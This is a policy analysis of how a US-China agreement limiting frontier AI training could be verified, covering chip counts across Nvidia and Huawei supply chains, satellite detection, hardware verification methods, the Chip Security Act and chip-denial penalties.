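China can probably train models near the frontier on its own chips, so an agreement that limits training would have to count the chips Chinese factories make as well as those Nvidia sells. No count will be perfect, and an error matters if the uncounted chips could train a forbidden model in a data centre that nobody notices.

### Known, new and hidden chips

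Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring. In *How to Catch a GPU* they derive three tasks from it:

| Task | What counts as success | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Inspectors, cameras, re-running declared work, shutdown as a last resort |
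| Bring new chips under monitoring | Every new chip that could contribute to a breach goes to a monitored facility | Tracking from factory to data centre, controls on transfers |
| Find hidden chips | No unknown facility is above the compute threshold | Satellites, electricity and sales records, informants |

One analysis sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that they focus mostly on chips that inspectors already watch. Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones get less attention, although each affects how hard the other is. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored data centre, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, the hidden stock can't grow and slowly becomes obsolete. If some factories' chips aren't counted, inspectors have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

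Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips today because they would have few companies to watch: TSMC for processors and packaging, three makers of HBM, and ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could order it to stop production. For now, a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

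This list describes the supply chain behind Nvidia, AMD and Google much better than the one behind Huawei. Since SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, ASML's delivery records can't be used to estimate its output. The foreign HBM suppliers' records are more useful, but will become less so as CXMT's production grows. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They make a good case that a government can track chips if it controls the factories or can send inspectors into them, but it may be unable to do either with a rival's factories.

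### What outsiders can count today

Public sources identify the owners of most AI chips but the locations of few. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, Epoch AI traces 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to specific companies, 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. It used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for large sites, so a broader search would find more.

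Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips untraced, and treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million Nvidia H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

The 20.2 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI usually uses, rather than physical chips. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity by the number of H100s that would match it. In a changelog, Epoch AI (2026) describes an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of its total, which implies a total of about 20 million in that unit. Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, and it corrected the figure in April. The error occurred even though nobody was trying to mislead Epoch AI and it was working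 with the better documented of the two supply chains.

Epoch AI explains that most of its numbers come from the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom report. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and discloses much less, so estimates of its output depend more on analysts and the press. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government has a credible secret estimate. It may well have one, but it would be awkward to use in a dispute because the other side will ask where the number came from.

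Smuggling makes both countries' records less accurate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the number of H100s smuggled into China by late 2025 at between 100,000 and 1 million. American sales records place those chips in other countries, and their Chinese owners have reason not to disclose them. Epoch AI still says its ownership data leaves out smuggled chips, but according to its changelog, it added an estimate of them on 30 April 2026.

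Two honest governments could also disagree about the total if they convert chips to H100-equivalents differently. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds, or uses the 16-bit speed for a chip with no 8-bit mode. The draft agreement uses total processing performance, the measure in the American export rule. A chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits but has no 8-bit mode would therefore count as half an H100 by Epoch AI's method and as a whole one under the draft.

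### How small a data centre satellites can find

Governments can also look for the data centres themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment distinguishes them. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

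The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open-source project that used a program to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore gives almost no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies, which have better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

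Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese facilities. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on a similar scale, so power use alone doesn't identify a data centre. Even when a large data centre is found, someone has to visit it to find out what is in it.

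For these reasons Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would mainly track chips and their supply chain, and rely less on searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors can learn less from the size of any single site. They also see a benefit in export controls, which keep AI chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that must cooperate. The controls do concentrate ownership, but those on China also sent customers to Huawei, and so helped to create a second set of factories that inspectors would need to enter.

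### How the draft agreement would monitor production

Under the draft agreement, an international technical body would coordinate the tracking of every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring would begin where companies make processors and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

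Members would also declare the chips they already had. Within 120 days they would list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025), and they would update the list at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that members couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

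The draft would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years. Sales of equipment would need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, because a country could build up its factories and then withdraw from the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year.

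The draft cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to carry out of a factory than missiles, and the draft acknowledges that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the plants and compare the processors and memory going in with the finished chips coming out. They could at least tell AI chips from the phone chips that some of the same factories make, because AI chips have so much high-bandwidth memory.

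The agreement would also need to cover Taiwan, which could not easily sign it. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

There is no separate procedure for China's factories. The general rules would apply, so SMIC would have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips. The commentary describes the world's supply chain as narrow and cautions that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain" with some notable chips, but concludes that monitoring existing production still seems feasible. The definitions cover Chinese hardware because they measure a cluster by its speed and memory, regardless of who made it, and one of the examples is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

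A weakness in the draft's enforcement is that the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. On a plain reading, China could veto a finding that one of its own factories was impossible to track, and the United States could do the same for a factory in Arizona. The rules would also weigh more heavily on China, because the draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. China is behind in both and would have to stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

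### What a 5 percent gap could train

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state makes 1 million H100-class chips and declares 95 percent of them. That leaves 50,000 outside the count. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, then in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these set new performance records. A 95 percent accurate count could therefore miss enough chips to train a frontier model in three months. In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov considers whether Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the missing chips just under six months. A secret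 project would also need chips for experiments, so the missing 50,000 would be enough to attempt a forbidden model but not to keep up with the largest developers for long.

The missing chips would be hard to hide in one place. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, they would draw roughly 50 megawatts. The true figure may be nearer 70 megawatts, because an H100 draws 700 watts and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. Either figure is at least five times the reported limit for satellite detection, so detecting sites partly makes up for poor production records. It helps less if the owner spreads the chips over many sites or is willing to wait, since a cluster of 10,000 chips, at the reported limit, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

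Percentages can make a count look better than it is. According to the draft agreement, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A, a US-China deal proposed by the research group AI Futures Project, aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If inspectors achieved that in the example state, they would miss 15,000 chips, which could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Worldwide, they would miss 300,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents.

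Conversely, a smaller producer has to hide a larger share of its output to conceal the same number of chips. For a country that makes 250,000 H100-equivalents, 50,000 is a fifth of output, and outsiders are more likely to notice a gap of that size. China's limited output reduces the uncertainty about its chip count, but that uncertainty will grow as SMIC and CXMT expand.

### Falling compute needs

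By the draft agreement's estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year. A model that would need all 50,000 missing chips today would need about 17,000 in a year and 5,600 in two. To keep that model out of reach, inspectors would have to account for 98.3 percent of the same million chips after one year and 99.4 percent after two. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold.

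If the parties lower the compute threshold to keep pace, the groups of chips they have to find shrink as follows, on the assumptions of the worked example:

| Size of training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of an output of 1 million | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 3.2% | 32 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.32% | 3 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.03% | 0.3 megawatts |

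Anthropic has supported 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for regulating large developers since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that 10^26 on its own could miss some capable models. A lower threshold is fairly easy to enforce in domestic regulation, where the developers are known companies that have to file reports. It is much harder to enforce between rivals. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs a cluster well below the reported limit for satellite detection, so detecting sites would no longer make up for a poor count of chip production. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10^27.

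Better chips make the search harder as well, because a data centre with the same power supply can do more computing each year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unworkable before tracking new ones does. If inspectors follow every chip from the factory, the number of chips a dangerous model needs matters much less. As that number falls, an agreement therefore depends more on access to the factories.

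Developers can also improve an old model without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. Kaplan compares Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, whose pretraining loss was almost identical. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, as Radar Digital reports, and the gains came from reinforcement learning. The draft agreement therefore sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models. In the example, 32 chips would reach that limit in 90 days. Satellites will not detect so few chips, and anyone can download a strong open-weight model to start from.

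Plan A assumes that it will be about ten years before anyone can build useful amounts of untrackable compute. One person replying to backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure makes secret projects easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. That follows if frontier training takes less compute than Plan A expects, although nobody in the thread estimates how much shorter the pause would be. The draft agreement tries to slow the fall in the compute needed for training by restricting research into more efficient methods. Its parties would then have to monitor research as well as track chips.

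### Factories that inspectors can enter, and factories they can't

A second supply chain would create a large gap in chip counts if inspectors were shut out of its factories. Otherwise, they would have more factories to visit.

If China admitted inspectors, they would need more staff and would have to learn how SMIC and Huawei make their chips, but their work would be much the same as at TSMC. China's advanced production is also concentrated in a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten's case for tracking depends on there being few factories, and two countries can own them as long as both let inspectors in. Plan A relies on such access. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that both governments would know where all the chips were, so neither could break the deal even if it wanted to. The missile treaty is also encouraging, because the United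 States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's former factories even though they never shared a supply chain for missiles.

If China kept inspectors out, other governments would have to infer its chip output from indirect evidence, such as the equipment and memory it imports. If they could estimate output to within 20 percent, the possible error for a country that makes 250,000 H100-equivalents a year would be 50,000, as in the worked example. At a million a year it would be 200,000, and after three years the total could reach 600,000 if every estimate was too low. Export controls limit the error by holding down Chinese production, but they also push China to replace the foreign suppliers whose records would help outsiders estimate that production.

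SMIC has a reason to refuse inspections while the controls last, because inspectors would see which foreign machines and parts it still depended on, and American officials could use that knowledge to cut off more of them. An agreement would probably have to forbid that use, and China would have to believe the promise. Chinese officials would also have doubts about American chips, especially any bought by secret government programmes. Under the draft agreement, even those purchases should have gone through traceable channels, but China could check that only if it saw the sellers' records.

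*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the Plan A team, describes the collapse of a deal as a bigger danger than a secret project. Chip factories that outsiders can't inspect make both more likely. A government that can't count its rival's chips might miss a breach, or it might wrongly suspect one and leave the deal.

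## Checking what chips do when neither side trusts the other's hardware

A full count of a country's chips would show how much training it could do, but not what the chips were being used for. An inspector in a declared data centre can't tell by looking whether the racks are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The developer could settle the question by opening its files, but they contain the model, and a rival who copied them would save months of training.

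In most proposals, the developer declares its work and an inspector tests the declaration. For each stage of training, the developer keeps a file and hands over its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. Later the inspector picks some stages at random, and a computer that both sides have secured checks those files against their hashes, runs the tests and releases only a pass or a fail.

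*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. All three wanted the tests to work, but rival governments would have to assume that the other side might be cheating, possibly with the chipmaker's help.

### Six approaches

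For a known data centre, an inspector has to establish that the declared work happened as described and that the chips did no other substantial work. A true account of one training run doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the policy institute RAND, describe six approaches. Each could verify an agreement by itself if fully developed, though the researchers would combine several.

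| Approach | What it records | Who must trust it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and models the chip runs | The inspector must trust the chip's maker, and the owner must trust that the feature can't spy or sabotage | Commercial versions exist, but probably wouldn't withstand a government |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Both sides must trust a separate device | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new networking hardware |
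| Analog sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power, heat and electromagnetic signals, plus repeated pieces of training | Both sides must trust the sensors and the computer that repeats the work | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No device, but staff must trust that they are safe | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | No device, but the owner must trust inspectors to keep to agreed questions | Could start soon |
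| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked systems | No device, but other countries must trust the agency's findings | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The built-in approach gives the most direct view of a chip's work. It relies mainly on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of every job and show which code and data produced which model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets several parties feed encrypted data into an agreed program without seeing each other's data.

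A network tap outside the chips copies a random sample of the data they exchange during training. Software then compares the sample with what the declared run should have produced.

Analog sensors measure the chips' physical activity, such as power draw. Suppose a declared training run should take a cluster 80 days, but the power readings show that its chips worked hard for 100. The owner would then have to explain the extra 20 days. Power readings reveal little about what the chips computed, so Baker and colleagues would also repeat some of the declared work.

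The remaining approaches depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of the 287 independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent (1 − 0.99^287). With 30 people, it would be about 26 percent. Real staff don't decide independently, because a government could choose loyal people and watch them closely. The number of people needed may also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

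In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme for reports of illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. That programme would help a government enforce its own law, but under a treaty, an engineer might have to report their own government to foreigners. Many countries would treat that as spying unless the treaty explicitly protected it.

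### Why built-in features depend so much on the maker

The owner of a chip needs to know that its security features won't leak secrets or shut it down, while the inspector needs to know that its records are true. As countries move to their own chips, owners have less to worry about, but inspectors find the records harder to trust. If a Chinese company trains on Nvidia chips, American inspectors might accept the records, but the company has more to fear. If it trains on Huawei chips, it can worry less about American interference, but the inspectors would have to rely on records from hardware whose designer and manufacturer both answer to the Chinese government.

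Governments are especially well placed to tamper with chips from their own factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates attacks on finished chips from attacks on production. A well-equipped state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. A flaw inserted during design or manufacturing spreads to the whole production run at no extra cost. The United States already has some of this access through its chip designers, and China is gaining it as Huawei and SMIC expand.

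If inspectors had the chip's design, they could look for such flaws by stripping sample chips layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the scans with the design. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design, so inspectors would also have to search the design for back doors.

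Software updates could also undermine an inspection. In most secure boot systems, the vendor decides which system software a chip will accept, so a government that could compel the vendor could have it approve a compromised version after the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's cryptographic key and letting the inspector approve software instead. That would protect the inspector, but the owner would then need assurance that the inspector couldn't misuse this power.

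All this work would have to cover each family of chips. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have each built or announced a form of confidential computing, but checking one company's version reveals little about another's. A government that wanted to cheat could run forbidden workloads on whichever approved chip had the weakest security. Adding a second stack increases the number of designs that inspectors have to study and that such a government could choose from.

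Security features also have a poor record even when no hostile government is involved. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has far more computing capacity than those chips provide.

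### The Chip Security Act

Location checking is the built-in chip feature closest to wide use. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look more distant. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server.

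Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is far less than the cost of the chips the network would monitor. But the check shows only where the chips are, not what they compute.

The Chip Security Act would use such checks against smuggling. According to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

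As an alternative to location checks, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) permits on-site audits or certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Under the committee's 2026 version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the provision for "periodic" audits because it doesn't require them to be unannounced. The objection is sound, since an owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

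The bill's supporters and a chip industry group disagree about whether the location checks are ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could build the checks. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, reports working prototypes on H100 chips. The method probably works on chips whose owners cooperate, but nobody has shown how well it would work across millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

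The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip-tracking requirements. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the defence bill includes the act and reports that Congress was expected to pass it within days.

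### China's questions about the H20

Chinese regulators had objected to such features long before Congress came close to requiring them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

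The regulator may have had commercial motives too, since Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips. But the worry about remote shutdown had a basis in American proposals. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a valid licence. The draft Chip Security Act was milder. According to CSIS, it avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. A Chinese official could still read that study as a plan to add those measures later.

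Nvidia also had no quick way to prove its denial. To check it, an outsider would have needed the H20's design, samples to take apart, and control over future software updates, all of which Nvidia would have been reluctant to give a Chinese regulator.

Location checks for export enforcement could make a treaty harder to negotiate because verifying the treaty would require much of the same technology. A chip needs a secret key and trusted system software both to prove its location and to certify its training runs. Location checks also require contact with an outside server, and some proposals for certifying training runs would add a licence that expires unless the inspector renews it. If Chinese regulators have already called these parts a security threat, Chinese negotiators will find it hard to accept them in a treaty.

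The Chip Security Act would put checks on chips that leave the United States, and American officials would use the results to enforce American rules. A treaty could instead require the same checks on both the United States' and China's chips, open the software to both countries and limit what it reports. American negotiators would have to show that these safeguards were real, after years in which the most prominent use of such checks was to keep chips out of China.

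Beijing's later response doesn't show how much damage the bill has done, because it was a reaction to three chip bills at once, including much broader export restrictions. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy told the United States to stop "weaponising" technology issues (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill could also help a treaty by giving Nvidia a reason to build and test location checks that diplomats might otherwise wait years for. These checks would be more useful to a later agreement if Nvidia published the software and kept it separate from anything that could disable a chip.

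### Methods that work with any chip

A separate monitoring device avoids some of these problems. It can be much simpler than an AI chip and doesn't need to be fast, and technicians can attach it to chips that are already running. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals use identical devices with an open design, perhaps developed jointly. Each side could watch the manufacturing and take apart a random sample. To prevent spying, the chips' owner could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data inspectors take away.

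Even a tap that works with any chip requires some knowledge of the chip. It can't interpret encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. Taps are most useful between individual chips, but the hardware connecting them is often proprietary or in the same package as the chip. A tap for an Nvidia cluster may not fit Huawei's optical links. Taps between servers or racks should be easier to install but capture less of the traffic.

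To interpret sensor readings, inspectors need reliable figures for how fast and efficient each type of chip is. If a chip is 20 percent faster than its maker admits, its owner can do the declared work and still have a sixth of the capacity left for something else. Inspectors could compare an unfamiliar chip with known ones, or take samples apart to work out how many operations it performs per clock cycle. An agreement would therefore have to give them sample chips and the programs to test them.

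Even good sensors leave a margin of error. The cluster of about 29,000 chips in the earlier example performs 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. If inspectors could measure its work only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. To enforce that limit on a cluster this size, inspectors would need an error below 1 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore think these methods suit the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing matters less.

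Re-running part of the work tests the declaration more directly. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and gives the inspector their hashes. The inspector picks a few segments between snapshots and repeats them on a trusted computer to see whether each leads to the next snapshot. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

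1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5 percent of the segments are false, repeating 60 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, those 60 are 0.6 percent of the total.

The formula assumes that the test always recognises a false segment. But small differences in arithmetic can make an honest repeat give a slightly different result, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. Researchers have produced snapshots that pass this kind of test even though nobody did the declared training. Re-running also can't reveal a training run that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors.

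Fragmentation makes it hard to choose which chips should do the re-running. If an American inspector used Huawei chips to check a Huawei training run, those chips might have the same back door as the developer's. The developer could convert its code to run on the inspector's chips, but the results would then match the original run less closely. The inspector could also use software that imitates a Huawei chip on trusted hardware, but one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said this could be around 10,000 times slower. At that rate, checking one segment in the example would take as much computing as the whole original run.

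Both sides could share control of the computer instead. The inspector would supply the chips and guard them in an inner room, while the host controlled the outer room, blocked radio signals and checked that nobody carried data out. Export controls complicate this, because a trusted cluster of advanced American chips in China would need an American licence. A treaty would need to exempt inspection equipment or provide a site in a third country where both sides could bring their chips.

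On-site inspectors can do much of the basic checking without new technology, such as matching chips to a declared list, looking for extra cables, sealing equipment and checking cameras for tampering. They need short-notice access to any rack, and the host needs to escort them so they don't steal secrets. But they can't see which model the chips are training.

The methods would work better if both countries used common standards for declarations. Developers would have to label training and other work in the same way, identify where the model and data are in memory, and use the same hash format. Rivals could develop these standards before agreeing on any limit, because the standards needn't reveal how either side trains its models.

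### What works now and what needs research

Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI hardware by how ready they are. Those that matter most for checking declared chips are:

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, coarse power monitoring, cloud companies' usage records |
| Near-term, needing engineering | Software location checks, chip registries, commercial features that certify which software a chip runs |
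| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, tamper-resistant monitoring processors, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

Ansari based the ratings on published work about each method and didn't test any of the methods. Some also depend heavily on cooperation. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Inspection is ready in the sense that inspectors can enter a building and count chips, but the most demanding version, with short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, isn't yet feasible.

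Commercial security features have a similar gap. Nvidia's H100 can certify a small job in isolation, but the version Ansari describes doesn't cover work spread over several chips, so it can't certify frontier training. A more ambitious design puts a separate processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor everything going in and out. Its designers are confident some version is possible but think strong physical security could take several years.

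Location checks have shown recent signs of progress, but confirming that a chip is in Singapore doesn't reveal what it has trained. Lack of funding has been one constraint on solving the harder problems. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of them had received little or no work. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on separate processors to monitor the chips, enough to buy fewer than 140 H100s at $30,000 each.

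Governments could begin with inspections, power meters and protection for whistleblowers while researchers develop the other methods. Ansari cites an estimate that features inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in April 2026, that point would therefore come between late 2031 and 2034. Today the United States could probably impose such a feature on most of the world's new AI chips by ordering a few American designers to include it. By the 2030s Huawei may be making many more chips, and China would have to agree to put the feature in those. Separate devices don't have to wait for a new generation of chips, but precise monitoring could require one for every AI chip, and companies would have to make and install millions of them.

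## Denying chips as a penalty, and what a second supplier changes

Better monitoring would let the parties to an agreement catch a breach sooner, but Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) returns to an article in which Iklé distinguished responses that restore the situation before the agreement from responses that leave the violator worse off. Restoration deters little, because a violator gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

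A small calculation shows why the size of the penalty matters. Let G be what a state gains from a breach that nobody detects, p the chance of detection, and L the loss that others impose beyond restoration. On average, cheating pays if

(1 − p)G > pL.

If a government loses nothing when it is caught, so that L is zero, it can expect to gain from cheating whenever detection is less than certain. If inspectors catch 90 percent of breaches, L has to exceed a ninth of G, the gain from cheating undetected. Suppose the penalty is a ban on chip sales, and another supplier makes up nine-tenths of the loss. For the remaining tenth to deter cheating, the original loss would have to be ten times as large, which is more than G. If a government believed that a forbidden model would give it a decisive lead over its rivals, G might be too large for any trade penalty to match.

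Iklé also doubted that penalties would last, because the injured country might care more about other policies and world opinion would soon move on. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful, noting that an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's nuclear decisions in the 1990s. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts also observed that governments rarely punish a breach that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, took little interest in North Korea's breach.

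Agreements can also reward membership. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it. Industry needs some of those chemicals, which gives countries a reason to join.

### Belfield's chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the same idea to chips. The paper proposes four institutions, each of which uses access to advanced chips as an incentive:

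| Institution | What it would do | How it would use chips |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make companies report large training runs and, later, seek approval for them | Stop companies that refuse from building up large clusters |
| International AI Agency | Set common safeguards, check compliance and share benefits | Decide which states qualify for imports |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Bar members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to states that don't comply | Reward compliance with supply and punish breaches by ending it |
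| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models jointly with American companies and allied governments | Buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively |

The AI agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Secure Chips Agreement copies a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports if the receiving country lacks IAEA safeguards. A state that accepted the AI agency's safeguards could buy chips, and a state that lost access could regain it by complying.

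Belfield would build the agreement gradually out of existing export controls. Exporting countries would first set up a registry of chips, which could start with reports from six companies. They would then make the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that went missing, and later require security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only after taking these steps.

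Exporters that regulated their developers would have a reason to take part, because they wouldn't want a "compute haven" to attract business by having no rules, as tax havens do with low taxes. Importers would join so they could keep buying chips.

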